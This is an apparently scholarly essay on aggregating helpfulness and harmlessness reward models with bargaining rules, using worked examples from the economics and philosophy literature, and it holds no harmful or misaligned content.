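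Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a defence of this kind in *The Sign Estimator*. They assume that each user chooses between responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own scores. A user who cares more about a difference then chooses more consistently, so spread does measure strength of preference. They cite Harsanyi to justify maximising the population's average score, but acknowledge a gap in the argument because their scores describe outcomes that are certain, while Harsanyi's theorem is about gambles.

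However, they also show that ordinary fitting doesn't recover this average. In their example, 70% of users score a response at 1, compared with 0 for the alternative, and the other 30% score it at $-M$. With $M = 3$, the average is −0.2, so a utilitarian should reject the response. But users choose it 52.6% of the time, because $0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 0.526$, and a single reward model fitted to those choices scores it at about +0.10. With $M = 100$, the average falls to −29.3, but the fitted score only falls to +0.05. For normally distributed features, Aouad and colleagues prove that the fitted model weights each user by how variable their choices are, so the most decided users count least.

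Consistency can also be a poor guide to importance for a single person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally large. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. They instead ask annotators how much they would pay for an improvement. Five annotators answered for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, taking roughly 6% to 10% longer per pair than for plain comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone.

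Money provides a common unit across prompts, but comparing across people is harder. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which removes any evidence that one annotator cares more than another overall. This is reasonable because they want to recover one developer's preferences rather than balance several people's.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, make the general objection to Harsanyi-style defences, which is that choice data cannot settle which scale is right, so the analyst has to pick one. Suppose 90% of one population gain 1 from a policy and 10% lose 1, while in a second population of equal size 30% gain 1 and 70% lose 1. Adding the two populations' average gains gives +0.4, so the policy is judged beneficial. Tripling every number in the second population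 changes the total to −0.4 and reverses the judgment, even though people make exactly the same choices. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when his assumptions nearly hold, but this supports adding up the scores, not any particular set of weights.

Scale invariance suits reward models that developers fit to ordinary comparisons or write as programs. It's the wrong axiom for a developer who has measured importance directly, using the same unit for every reward, because it discards that measurement.

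### Scores that bend

Even scale invariance protects only partly against noisy labels. The flipped labels above reduced a three-point gap by 59%, but they would reduce a one-point gap by only 43%, to 0.57. Because noise compresses large differences more than small ones, it changes the reward scale nonlinearly while preserving the order of the responses. Both the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule are sensitive to nonlinear changes.

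In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) study this problem and name reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of its sources. In their example, two parties choose a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Party 1 has cost $x^2$, party 2 has cost $(1-x)^2$, and disagreement costs each of them 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both pick $x = 0.5$. Replacing party 1's cost with $x^4$ doesn't change how it ranks the options, but the Nash choice moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice to about 0.62, both worse for party 1.

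They then ask what a mediator can do with much less information, knowing only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current point. They call the source of this information a direction oracle, and a series of yes-or-no comparisons is enough to approximate one. No procedure limited to directions can always find the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, since the two versions of the example have the same directions and different solutions. Their own rule repeats the step

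$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha_k \sum_i \lVert x_k - x_i^* \rVert \, g_i(x_k)$$

where $x_i^*$ is party $i$'s favorite point, $g_i$ is a vector of length one in its preferred direction, and $\alpha_k$ sets the step size. A party that is further from its favorite point therefore has more influence. In the example, party 1 pulls down in proportion to $x$ and party 2 pulls up in proportion to $1-x$, so they balance at 0.5 under either cost function.

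The rule compares distances instead of scores. This is natural when $x$ is a location or a share of a budget, and Gupta and colleagues test the rule on positioning agents in a formation and on dividing a stock portfolio. In language model training, $x$ would be the network's weights, and the distance between two sets of weights is not an obvious measure of how much anyone has lost. Their convergence proof also assumes strongly convex costs, which neural networks do not generally have.

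### Where gains start

Three of the four rules, in their usual form, measure gains from a disagreement point, which a developer can choose in several ways. The table applies three possible disagreement points to the two-reward picture. It assumes that a policy that refuses every request would score 0 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and that the developer's minimum acceptable scores are 10 and 4. Maximin here means maximizing the smaller of the two gains.

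| Disagreement point | Scores | Nash product | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (10, 2) | (25, 5) | (22, 5.6) | (15, 7) |
| Refusal | (0, 5) | (12.5, 7.5) | (16.7, 6.7) | (10, 8) |
| Minimum acceptable | (10, 4) | (20, 6) | (20, 6) | (13.3, 7.3) |

Switching the disagreement point from the starting model to refusal halves the helpfulness score of the policy that the Nash product selects. The equally weighted sum selects (30, 2) in both cases, even though that policy does not meet the minimum.

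Refusal is a poor disagreement point for a harmlessness reward, even though it seems like the natural equivalent of walking away from a negotiation. If a refusal scored 8, as the safest possible response well might, no policy could improve on that score. Every product of gains would then be zero or negative, leaving no policy for the Nash rule to select.

A minimum acceptable score is easier to defend, but the result depends on whether a developer uses it as a constraint or as the disagreement point. The Nash choice of (25, 5) already meets the minimum of 4 for harmlessness, so adding the minimum as a constraint would change nothing. Using it as the disagreement point moves the choice to (20, 6), because the harmlessness gain at (25, 5) falls from 3 to 1, and one more point would double that gain.

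Using the starting model as the reference point ensures that training improves every reward, but it also makes the result depend on earlier training. If an earlier round had already raised harmlessness from 2 to 4, the Nash product would again pick (20, 6), so previous safety training would push the next round towards more safety. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes the same effect among people, who can strengthen their position by improving their fallback. When developers bargain anew at each training step, as Navon and colleagues do, the reference point moves with the model. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) computes a disagreement point instead of fixing one in advance. Its method first lets the objectives compete until they approximately reach a Nash equilibrium, then measures gains from the losses there.

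Setting the disagreement point at the worst attainable scores requires no judgment, but bad options can distort the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans. Under those two theories, cash transfers score (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism (20, 0) and a disease eradication project (15, 9). The worst scores are (10, 0), and with equal credence in each theory the Nash product picks eradication, since $5 \times 9 = 45$ and the other two options score zero. Adding a proposal for harmful experiments on rats, which scores (−50, 0), makes cash transfers win by $60 \times 10 = 600$ to $65 \times 9 = 585$, even though nobody would fund the experiments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores on the Pareto frontier only. Language models need this correction too, because a model can always produce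 low-scoring gibberish.

A very low disagreement score for one objective can cancel a large weight on it. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness an exponent of 0.99 and harmlessness 0.01, and the options are mixtures of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the disagreement point is (−1000, 0), the Nash product picks (0, 1), the best outcome for harmlessness. Helpfulness has already gained 1,000 points there, so another point would increase its gain by only 0.1%.

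### Where gains end

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also needs an ideal point. To estimate it, a developer has to train a separate policy on each reward alone. The estimate depends on how long each policy is trained and how far it may move from the starting model. It can also be too high if a policy exploits errors in its reward model.

Overestimating a reward's ideal score shifts the outcome in favor of that reward, and underestimating it does the opposite. With the starting model as the disagreement point and the correct ideal of (30, 8), the rule picks (22, 5.6). If the helpfulness run stops early at 26, the choice becomes (20.4, 5.9), and if exploitation of the reward model inflates the score to 40, it becomes (25, 5). The developer must also decide whether to calculate the ideal point using policies that score below the disagreement point on another reward. With refusal as the disagreement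 point, excluding these policies lowers the ideal helpfulness score from 30 to 25 and moves the choice from (16.7, 6.7) to (15.6, 6.9).

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that fairness requires this kind of normalisation. They consider a single predictor that serves several groups of people. For group $g$, let $E_g$ be this predictor's average error, $B_g$ the error of a simple baseline, and $M_g$ the error of the best predictor for that group alone. The group's relative improvement is then

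$$\rho_g = \frac{B_g - E_g}{B_g - M_g}$$

They maximise the smallest relative improvement, $\rho_g$, across groups, which they prove is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In their main example, a model predicts workers' incomes in North Dakota from age, which is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. A common alternative, minimising the largest shortfall from any group's best predictor, gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but leaves white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives both groups 57%. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature in their data, the two groups' possible improvements were within 25% of each other only 27% of the time.

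Han and colleagues say their framework also applies when evaluation metrics replace groups, and they suggest using it in future to compare language models across benchmarks. Their argument against absolute comparisons seems at least as strong for reward models. Such comparisons mislead even between groups whose errors are measured in the same unit, and two reward models may not share a unit.

But dividing by the possible gain works poorly when that gain is tiny. If the starting model is already almost as concise as possible, the rule counts half of a negligible improvement in conciseness the same as half of a large improvement in helpfulness. The fraction is also hard to estimate, and the error bound that Han and colleagues prove grows in inverse proportion to the smallest of the possible gains. Chen and Hooker object that a party whose gains greatly reduce what the others can gain can keep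 everyone close to the disagreement point.

### When the model becomes more capable

Monotonicity and independence both concern how a rule's choice responds to changes in the set of options. For language models, the set most commonly changes because a more capable model can write responses the old one could not. Suppose the current policies offer gains of (10, 0), (0, 10), a compromise of (7, 7), and mixtures of these. All four rules pick the compromise. The table shows their choices after two upgrades, with the disagreement point unchanged.

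| Rule | Upgrade adds (10, 5.5) | Upgrade adds (12, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (10, 5.5) | (7, 7) |
| Nash product | (10, 5.5) | (7, 7) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7, 7) | (7.5, 6.3) |
| Maximin | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |

Adding (10, 5.5) leaves both best scores at 10, so under individual monotonicity neither gain should fall. The sum and the Nash product violate this requirement, since both lower the harmlessness gain from 7 to 5.5. Han and colleagues count this against the Nash product because a more expressive model can leave some groups worse off. Adding (12, 0) tests independence. No rule selects this policy, which is very helpful but does nothing for harmlessness, yet adding it lowers the harmlessness gain by 0.7 points under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

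Independence seems right in the second case. The traditional reason for counting unchosen options is that they raise what a party can aspire to, but a reward model has no aspirations. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, offer a better reason. They borrow an example in which four children would each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other, while a fifth child lives only under the second. A planner who sees only how each child ranks the two options would side with the four. A planner who also knows how the children rank other outcomes, including some not on offer, can see that the four children's preferences are trivial and the fifth child's is not.

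Unchosen options can therefore help a developer interpret a scale, but the scale doesn't have to change with every upgrade. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of a rule that divides each person's scores by their range and then adds them up. One takes the range from the options currently available, and the other takes it from all possible options in the setting. The second suits reward models better because a developer can score a fixed reference set of good and bad responses once and keep that range when the model improves.

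Monotonicity is harder to judge. In the first upgrade, the new policy gains 3 points of helpfulness and loses 1.5 of harmlessness. Some developers would want that trade, while others would call any drop in harmlessness a regression. Individual monotonicity does little to prevent such drops, because a more capable model usually raises several best scores at once, and the axiom then no longer applies to all of them. Strong monotonicity would prevent them, but only maximin satisfies it, and maximin requires comparable units.

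A developer can get much of the same protection by making the previous model's scores the new disagreement point. The Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, in its usual two-reward form, would then both select outcomes with at least 7 on each reward, and both would stay at (7, 7) after either upgrade. But this makes an early compromise hard to revise.

### Copies and near-copies

Symmetry requires a rule to treat reward models alike, which is only reasonable if the developer has decided sensibly what counts as a separate model. If a developer starts with two reward models and adds two exact copies of the harmlessness model, a symmetric rule can give harmlessness more weight even though the copies add no new information.

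| Rule | One harmlessness model | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (30, 2) | (25, 5) | (25, 5) |
| Nash product | (25, 5) | (20, 6) | (17.5, 6.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (22, 5.6) | (22, 5.6) | (22, 5.6) |
| Maximin | (15, 7) | (15, 7) | (15, 7) |

Adding a copy of the harmlessness reward model has the same effect on the sum as doubling the harmlessness scores. Doubling the scores doesn't change which policy maximizes the Nash product, but adding a copy can, because it squares the harmlessness gain. The other two rules depend only on the smallest gain or fraction, which a copy doesn't change.

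Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid the problem by giving each moral theory an exponent equal to one's credence in it. If someone lists a theory twice and divides the credence between the copies, the two factors multiply back to the original, since $x^{a}x^{b} = x^{a+b}$. A developer can likewise give exponents of ½ to helpfulness and ¼ to each of two harmlessness models, which returns the Nash choice to (25, 5). Splitting a weight between copies also leaves a weighted sum unchanged. With either method, the developer still has to decide which reward models measure the same thing.

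Adding an exact copy of a reward model doesn't change the result under maximin or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but adding a near copy can. Five harmlessness models trained on different samples will disagree slightly. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of the five scores will be 1.16 points below the true score on average. Maximin then favors harmlessness more than it would with a single model, although the extra models measure nothing new.

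### The parallel debate about moral theories

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should act. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash product with a weighted sum that first rescales each theory's scores to have the same range or standard deviation. They tentatively preferred the sum in their 2019 draft, but call the matter an open question in the published version. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a different form of bargaining, in which each theory controls a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it.

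One objection to the Nash product is that the choice it favors depends on how people group their decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between two theories that disagree about both choices, and the stakes are higher on a different choice under each theory. If she takes the decisions together, maximizing the Nash product means following each theory on its higher-stakes choice, and both theories score 9. If she takes them separately, it means tossing a coin for each, and both theories have an expected score of 0. The rescaled sum avoids this problem if the two issues are separable under both theories and the scale stays fixed. A developer faces the same problem with prompts, since bargaining over each prompt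 separately rules out trades in which a reward model loses on one prompt and gains on another.

Another objection to coin tosses is that people torn between two charities often want to split their money. Splitting can maximize the Nash product, but when the scores are proportional to the money given, a lottery that sends everything to one charity does equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept the lottery. They consider the reply that if many people ran such lotteries, the total would be split anyway, but reject it because it addresses a different problem, how to coordinate many people.

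For a language model, the lottery corresponds to a policy that gives a harmful but useful answer half the time and refuses the other half. Its average scores can match those of a policy that always gives a careful, partly helpful answer, and any rule that uses only average scores then treats the two policies as equal. The scores average out over millions of conversations, but each user sees only a few responses.

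## Non-convex trade-offs, for single responses and for averages

A developer can apply a bargaining rule to each response or to the model's average scores, and the two approaches can favor opposite behavior. Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, each scored as a pair with helpfulness first. Response A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1), and C, a compromise, scores (0.4, 0.4). The disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1).

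No weighted sum picks C. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, A totals $w$, B totals $1-w$ and C totals 0.4, and at least one of A and B always totals 0.5 or more. The Nash product, maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule all pick C when applied to single responses, because A and B each score zero on one reward model.

The result changes when we compare average scores. Choosing between A and B by coin toss gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than C's on both rewards.

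| Policy | Average scores | Average of the products | Product of the averages | Average of the lowest scores | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule ranks these policies in the same order as maximin, since each party's possible gain is 1. But half the users get A and half get B, so no user receives an answer that scores (0.5, 0.5).

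### Two criteria for several rewards

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies on several rewards at once, have a name for each approach. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) means combining the scores of each outcome and then averaging. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) means averaging first. If $W$ is the combining rule and $r$ is the list of scores,

$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[W(r)\big], \qquad \text{SER} = W\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

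ESR combines the rewards for each response and then averages the results, while SER averages each reward first and then combines the averages. The two are the same for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small problem where they differ for the Nash product. Two extreme actions each have a product of 9 and a middle action has a product of 16, but choosing each extreme half the time gives average returns whose product is 25. ESR selects the middle action, SER selects the mixture of extremes, and a weighted sum selects one of the extremes.

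Per-response combination does not always favor the steadier policy. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries using the utility $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The first yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second yields (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery scores higher under SER, 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, 19.4 to 19, because squaring magnifies the rare value of 10.

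The Nash product has a similar weakness when both scores rise and fall together. A policy that scores (4, 4) half the time and (0, 0) the other half has an average product of 8, while a policy that always scores (2.5, 2.5) has an average product of 6.25. Taking the square root of each product before averaging reverses the order, giving 2 for the first policy and 2.5 for the second. The choice to apply a root or a logarithm therefore matters to a developer who combines scores per response, but not to one who combines averages, because neither function changes which averages have the largest product.

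### When each criterion fits

Hayes and colleagues recommend SER when people care about the results of many runs of a policy, and ESR when they care about a single run. If regulators cap a power plant's emissions over a whole year, a clean day can make up for a dirty one, so the operator should apply the utility to the average. If they fine the plant for every day above a limit, the operator should apply the utility to each day separately. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a patient who undergoes a treatment once with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and delay.

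Language model developers care mostly about total response length and total computing cost, so averages suit these objectives. Combining rewards within each response suits harmlessness better, because refusing one user does not undo a dangerous answer to another.

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can require considering several timescales. In their example, a company that assigns three workers to toxic tasks has to limit each worker's dose on a single day, over a month and over many months, and each limit favors a different schedule. Kim and colleagues propose a way to consider both single outcomes and averages. They transform the scores of each outcome, average the results, and then apply a second rule to the averages.

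This method can select the compromise, C, while still using averages. If a developer takes the square root of each score before averaging, C becomes (0.63, 0.63), while A and B stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coin toss between A and B still averages (0.5, 0.5), so C now maximizes the Nash product of the averages.

ESR becomes harder to optimize when scores build up over a conversation. Kim and colleagues show that the best next action then depends on the rewards already collected. In their example, increasing the amount of the first reward earned at step one changes the best second action from the middle one to an extreme one. A chatbot trained this way might have to answer the same follow-up question more cautiously if its first answer was helpful but risky.

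### Fairness before and after the coin toss

Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, object to settling bargains by lottery because people have to live with the outcome. They imagine an egalitarian society in which two free people toss a coin to decide who becomes the other's slave. Both may prefer the gamble to staying free, and it gives them equal prospects, but few people would call the society egalitarian after the toss. Conley and Wilkie suggest that the disagreement is about whether fairness applies to opportunities or to results.

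Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, has a different objection to the coin toss. Like Harsanyi, he holds that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. He therefore considers the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule irrational when, applied to averages, they rank the toss above both A and B. He defends the relative utilitarian rule, which divides each score by its range, measured from the disagreement point, and adds the results. This rule ranks A, B and every mixture of the two equally, all above C.

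Peitler accepts that the arbitrator may then give one party everything, and notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. He thinks a coin toss seems fair partly because people like to see that they had an equal chance. It also breaks ties and prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a favorite. To set the first reason aside, he suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Language models already sample in secret, in the sense that users see one answer and never learn what else they might have received.

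Per-response combination also passes Peitler's test, because it assigns a toss the average value of its outcomes. But it still selects C, even though the toss has a higher average on both rewards. Combining averages with the Nash product avoids this inefficiency but ranks the toss above both of its outcomes. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum avoids both problems, and no weighted sum selects C. A developer who wants the compromise has to accept lower averages or transform the scores first.

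### Why achievable averages form a convex set

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The scores of A, B and C do not form a convex set, but the achievable averages do. Let $\rho(x)$ be the share of prompts that are $x$. The average score of a policy $\pi$ on reward model $k$ is

$$u_k(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

This formula only multiplies the policy's probabilities by fixed numbers and adds the results. If a developer uses policy $\pi_1$ for a random share $\lambda$ of responses and $\pi_2$ for the rest, the averages are therefore

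$$u\big(\lambda \pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2\big) = \lambda\, u(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, u(\pi_2)$$

Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 traces the line between the two policies' averages. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues credit the convexity result to Lu and colleagues in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024). They also prove that for a finite problem the set is a polytope, which has flat sides and finitely many corners.

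The random choice has to happen once per response. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so sampling from a fixed-weight average of the two policies' next-token probabilities would switch between A and B within a single answer. A single network can still reproduce the mixture if, after the first few tokens, it gives more weight to whichever policy was more likely to have written them.

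A limit on the distance from the starting model keeps the set convex. The KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the mixture of the divergences:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\lambda \pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \le \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_1 \| \pi_{\text{ref}}] + (1-\lambda) D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_2 \| \pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

If two policies are within the KL limit, so is every mixture of them, so the set of achievable average rewards stays convex. The limit can give this set curved sides, in which case it is no longer a polytope. If the developer instead subtracts a KL penalty from each average reward, a mixture of two policies scores at least as well as the corresponding point on the straight line between their scores, so the frontier still never bends inward.

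The KL limit can keep the compromise response C in use even when a coin toss between A and B has better average rewards. In one example, the starting model gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. Under a KL limit of 0.5, maximizing the Nash product raises the combined share of A and B from 2% to only about 27%. The average rewards rise from 0.402 to about 0.427, well short of the coin toss's 0.5.

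### Weights that reproduce each rule

Any point on the frontier of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights of a weighted sum that the point maximizes. Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies can randomize, the policies that maximize a weighted sum with positive weights are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. When the frontier is curved, as under a KL limit, an endpoint may need a weight of zero on one reward.

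For averages, therefore, a weighted sum can reach any frontier point that the other three rules reach. But even the right weights may not single out that point, because other points can tie with it. In the earlier two-reward example, the Nash product chooses (25, 5), the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses (22, 5.6) and maximin chooses (15, 7). These points all maximize helpfulness plus five times harmlessness, with a total of 50, because they lie on the same straight edge of the frontier. The point (10, 8), where helpfulness has gained nothing, lies on that edge too and has the same total.

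A developer who used these weights could therefore end up anywhere on that edge. Small changes to the weights don't help, because the sum is highest at (25, 5) with a harmlessness weight of 4.9 and at (10, 8) with a weight of 5.1. Qiu and colleagues count this poor control against the weighted sum, even though it can reach every Pareto optimal policy.

A KL penalty breaks such ties, but the outcome can still be sensitive to the weights. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. With equal weights, the trained model gives A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time, for average rewards of (0.48, 0.48). Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the share of A to 79% and moves the average rewards to (0.83, 0.15).

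The weights that match the Nash product are the reciprocals of the gains, as in the proof of Nash's theorem. Each weight is the rate at which the logarithm of the product grows as that average rises:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{u_k - d_k}$$

The gains at (25, 5) are 15 and 3, so the weights are 1/15 and 1/3, in the same one-to-five ratio as before. The reward with the smallest gain gets the largest weight.

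The developer doesn't know these gains in advance, but can update the weights during training. In *FedHV*, Dehghanpour, Azimi-Abarghouyi and Brinton (2026) do this for a network that learns several prediction tasks. They weight each task by the inverse of the gap between a fixed reference loss and the task's current loss, and credit the formula to Miranda and Von Zuben.

### What breaks the equivalence

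The equivalence fails if the policy cannot randomize. A developer who always serves the model's most probable response uses a deterministic policy. With a single prompt, such a policy must always give the same response, A, B or C, so C is on the frontier and no weighted sum reaches it. Qiu and colleagues confirm that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal policies in this setting.

The gap shrinks when a model answers many different prompts. A deterministic policy can give A to half of them and B to the other half, with the same averages as the coin toss. Choosing responses by prompt can also be much better than tossing coins. Suppose the possible responses to one prompt score (4, 0) or (0, 1), and those to an equally common prompt score (1, 0) or (0, 4). Choosing the helpful response to the first and the harmless response to the second gives averages of (2, 2). Maximizing the Nash product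 of the averages for each prompt separately means tossing a coin for both, which gives overall averages of only (1.25, 1.25).

A limited model class can also make the set of achievable average scores non-convex. For example, suppose a response has two parts, each in style $a$ or style $b$. The response $aa$ scores (1, 0), $bb$ scores (0, 1), and the inconsistent responses score (0, 0). If the model must choose each part independently, with probability $p$ of style $a$, its average scores are $(p^2, (1-p)^2)$. Maximizing any weighted sum then gives $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. Maximizing the Nash product gives $p = 0.5$, where the average scores are (0.25, 0.25), half of what a coin toss between $aa$ and $bb$ would achieve.

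Full language models can coordinate the parts of an answer, but a developer who trains only a small share of a network's weights may face similar limits. The developer can still reach any point on the straight line between two trained networks' average scores by keeping both networks and choosing between them at random. Averaging the networks' weights does not achieve this, because the scores aren't linear in the weights.

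Even a flexible network may stop short of the frontier. Dehghanpour and colleagues prove convergence, under certain conditions, towards Pareto stationary points, where some weighted average of the tasks' gradients is zero. At such a point, no small change to the network improves every task to first order, but a very different network might still be better on all of them. A developer who compares several finished training runs also has only a finite set of points to choose from, unless mixtures of the finished models are acceptable.

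### Bargaining without convexity

When mixtures are unavailable, the Nash product may have several maximizers. If the best options score (2, 1) and (1, 2) on helpfulness and harmlessness, both have a product of 2. A small measurement error can then decide between them. Raising the second option's helpfulness by 1%, to 1.01, raises its product to 2.02, making it the only maximizer. If the previous choice was (2, 1), helpfulness falls by almost half and harmlessness doubles. With mixtures allowed, the same change would only raise the second option's share from 50% to 51%.

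*Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys the ways economists have extended the bargaining rules to non-convex sets. Most of this work assumes free disposal, meaning that any party can give up part of its score. Under that assumption, the feasible set in this example contains every point between (0, 0) and either of the two options, and the ideal point is (2, 2).

| Extension | Choice between (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Cost |
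|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | both | no single choice |
| Zhou, with a fixed tie-break | always (2, 1), or always (1, 2) | one party wins every tie |
| Conley and Wilkie | (1, 1) | both options are better |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1, 1) | both options are better |
| Hougaard and Tvede | both | no single choice |

*An extension of the Nash bargaining problem and the Nash social welfare function* (Kaneko, 1980) selects every point that maximizes the product of the parties' scores. Nash's axioms still single out this rule if symmetry requires only that, in a symmetric problem, the mirror image of any chosen point is also chosen. The main step of the proof rescales the scores so that any two points with equal products become mirror images. For example, (3, 12) and (9, 4) both have a product of 36, and multiplying the second party's scores by ¾ turns them into (3, 9) and (9, 3). If these are the only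 efficient points, symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose both, and by scale invariance it must also choose both original points.

Xu and Yoshihara also describe their own refinement for choosing among product maximizers. It expresses each reward model's gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible for that model, then keeps the points whose smallest fraction is highest. Among (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), it picks (6, 6), whose smallest fraction is ½, compared with ⅓ for the other two. It can't choose between (2, 1) and (1, 2), because both have a smallest fraction of ½.

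Zhou proved in 1997 that if a rule returns a single point, always gives every party a gain, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and is scale invariant on convex sets, it must choose among the maximizers of a product with fixed exponents. According to Xu and Yoshihara, Qin, Tan and Wong later showed that, for two parties and equal exponents, there are exactly two such rules, one that breaks every tie in favor of the first party and one that breaks every tie in favor of the second. A developer could reasonably break ties in favor of harmlessness, for example, but this wouldn't prevent the jumps, because every way of selecting one maximizer is discontinuous, as Conley and Wilkie note.

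Their own rule is continuous. They first add all the lotteries and find the Nash point of the enlarged set, which serves only as a benchmark. They then move along the line from the disagreement point towards that benchmark and stop at the last point that is feasible without lotteries. For A, B and C, the benchmark is (0.5, 0.5) and they stop at C. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), the benchmark is (1.5, 1.5) and they stop at (1, 1).

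The loss of efficiency can be large. Xu and Yoshihara apply this rule to the options (1, 36), (2, 18) and (36, 1), which all have a product of 36. The rule picks (2, 2), although (2, 18) would give the second party 16 more points without lowering the first party's score. If the scores represent anything people value, that is a lot to give up for continuity.

Conley and Wilkie prove that the usual characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules still hold without convexity if free disposal holds and the efficiency axiom is weakened. These rules still return a single point, but another option may dominate it. Peitler's example is an L-shaped set with corners at $(1, x)$, $(x, 1)$ and $(x, x)$. With $x = 0.5$, the Nash product is maximized at both (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives (0.5, 0.5). When mixtures are available, both rules give (0.75, 0.75).

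On a finite list of policies, maximizing the smallest fraction of possible gain can leave dominated options tied with better ones. For example, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) all have a smallest fraction of 0.5. Hougaard and Tvede's efficient maximin rule compares only Pareto optimal options, so it removes (0.5, 0.5) and leaves the other two tied. Binois and colleagues point out that the rule may therefore reject the point closest to the line of equal fractions when a better point is available.

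### Tchebycheff weights

Developers who want a range of compromises can use a different kind of weighting, called Tchebycheff or Chebyshev scalarization. It minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_k\; \lambda_k \big(b_k + \iota - u_k(\pi)\big)$$

Here $b_k$ is the best attainable score on reward model $k$, $\lambda_k$ is a positive weight and $\iota$ is a very small positive number. Ignoring $\iota$, setting $\lambda_k = 1/(b_k - d_k)$ turns each shortfall into the fraction of the possible gain still missing. Minimizing the largest missing fraction is the same as maximizing the smallest achieved fraction, so the maximin form of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a special case of this method.

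Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff weights can reach every Pareto optimal policy, even when policies are deterministic. Setting $\lambda_k = 1/(b_k + \iota - u^*_k)$ makes every weighted shortfall at a point $u^*$ equal 1. A policy with a smaller maximum weighted shortfall would need a higher score than $u^*$ on every reward, which is impossible if $u^*$ is on the frontier. Equal weights therefore find C among the three single responses. On a straight frontier, where many points tie under a weighted sum, different Tchebycheff weights select different points.

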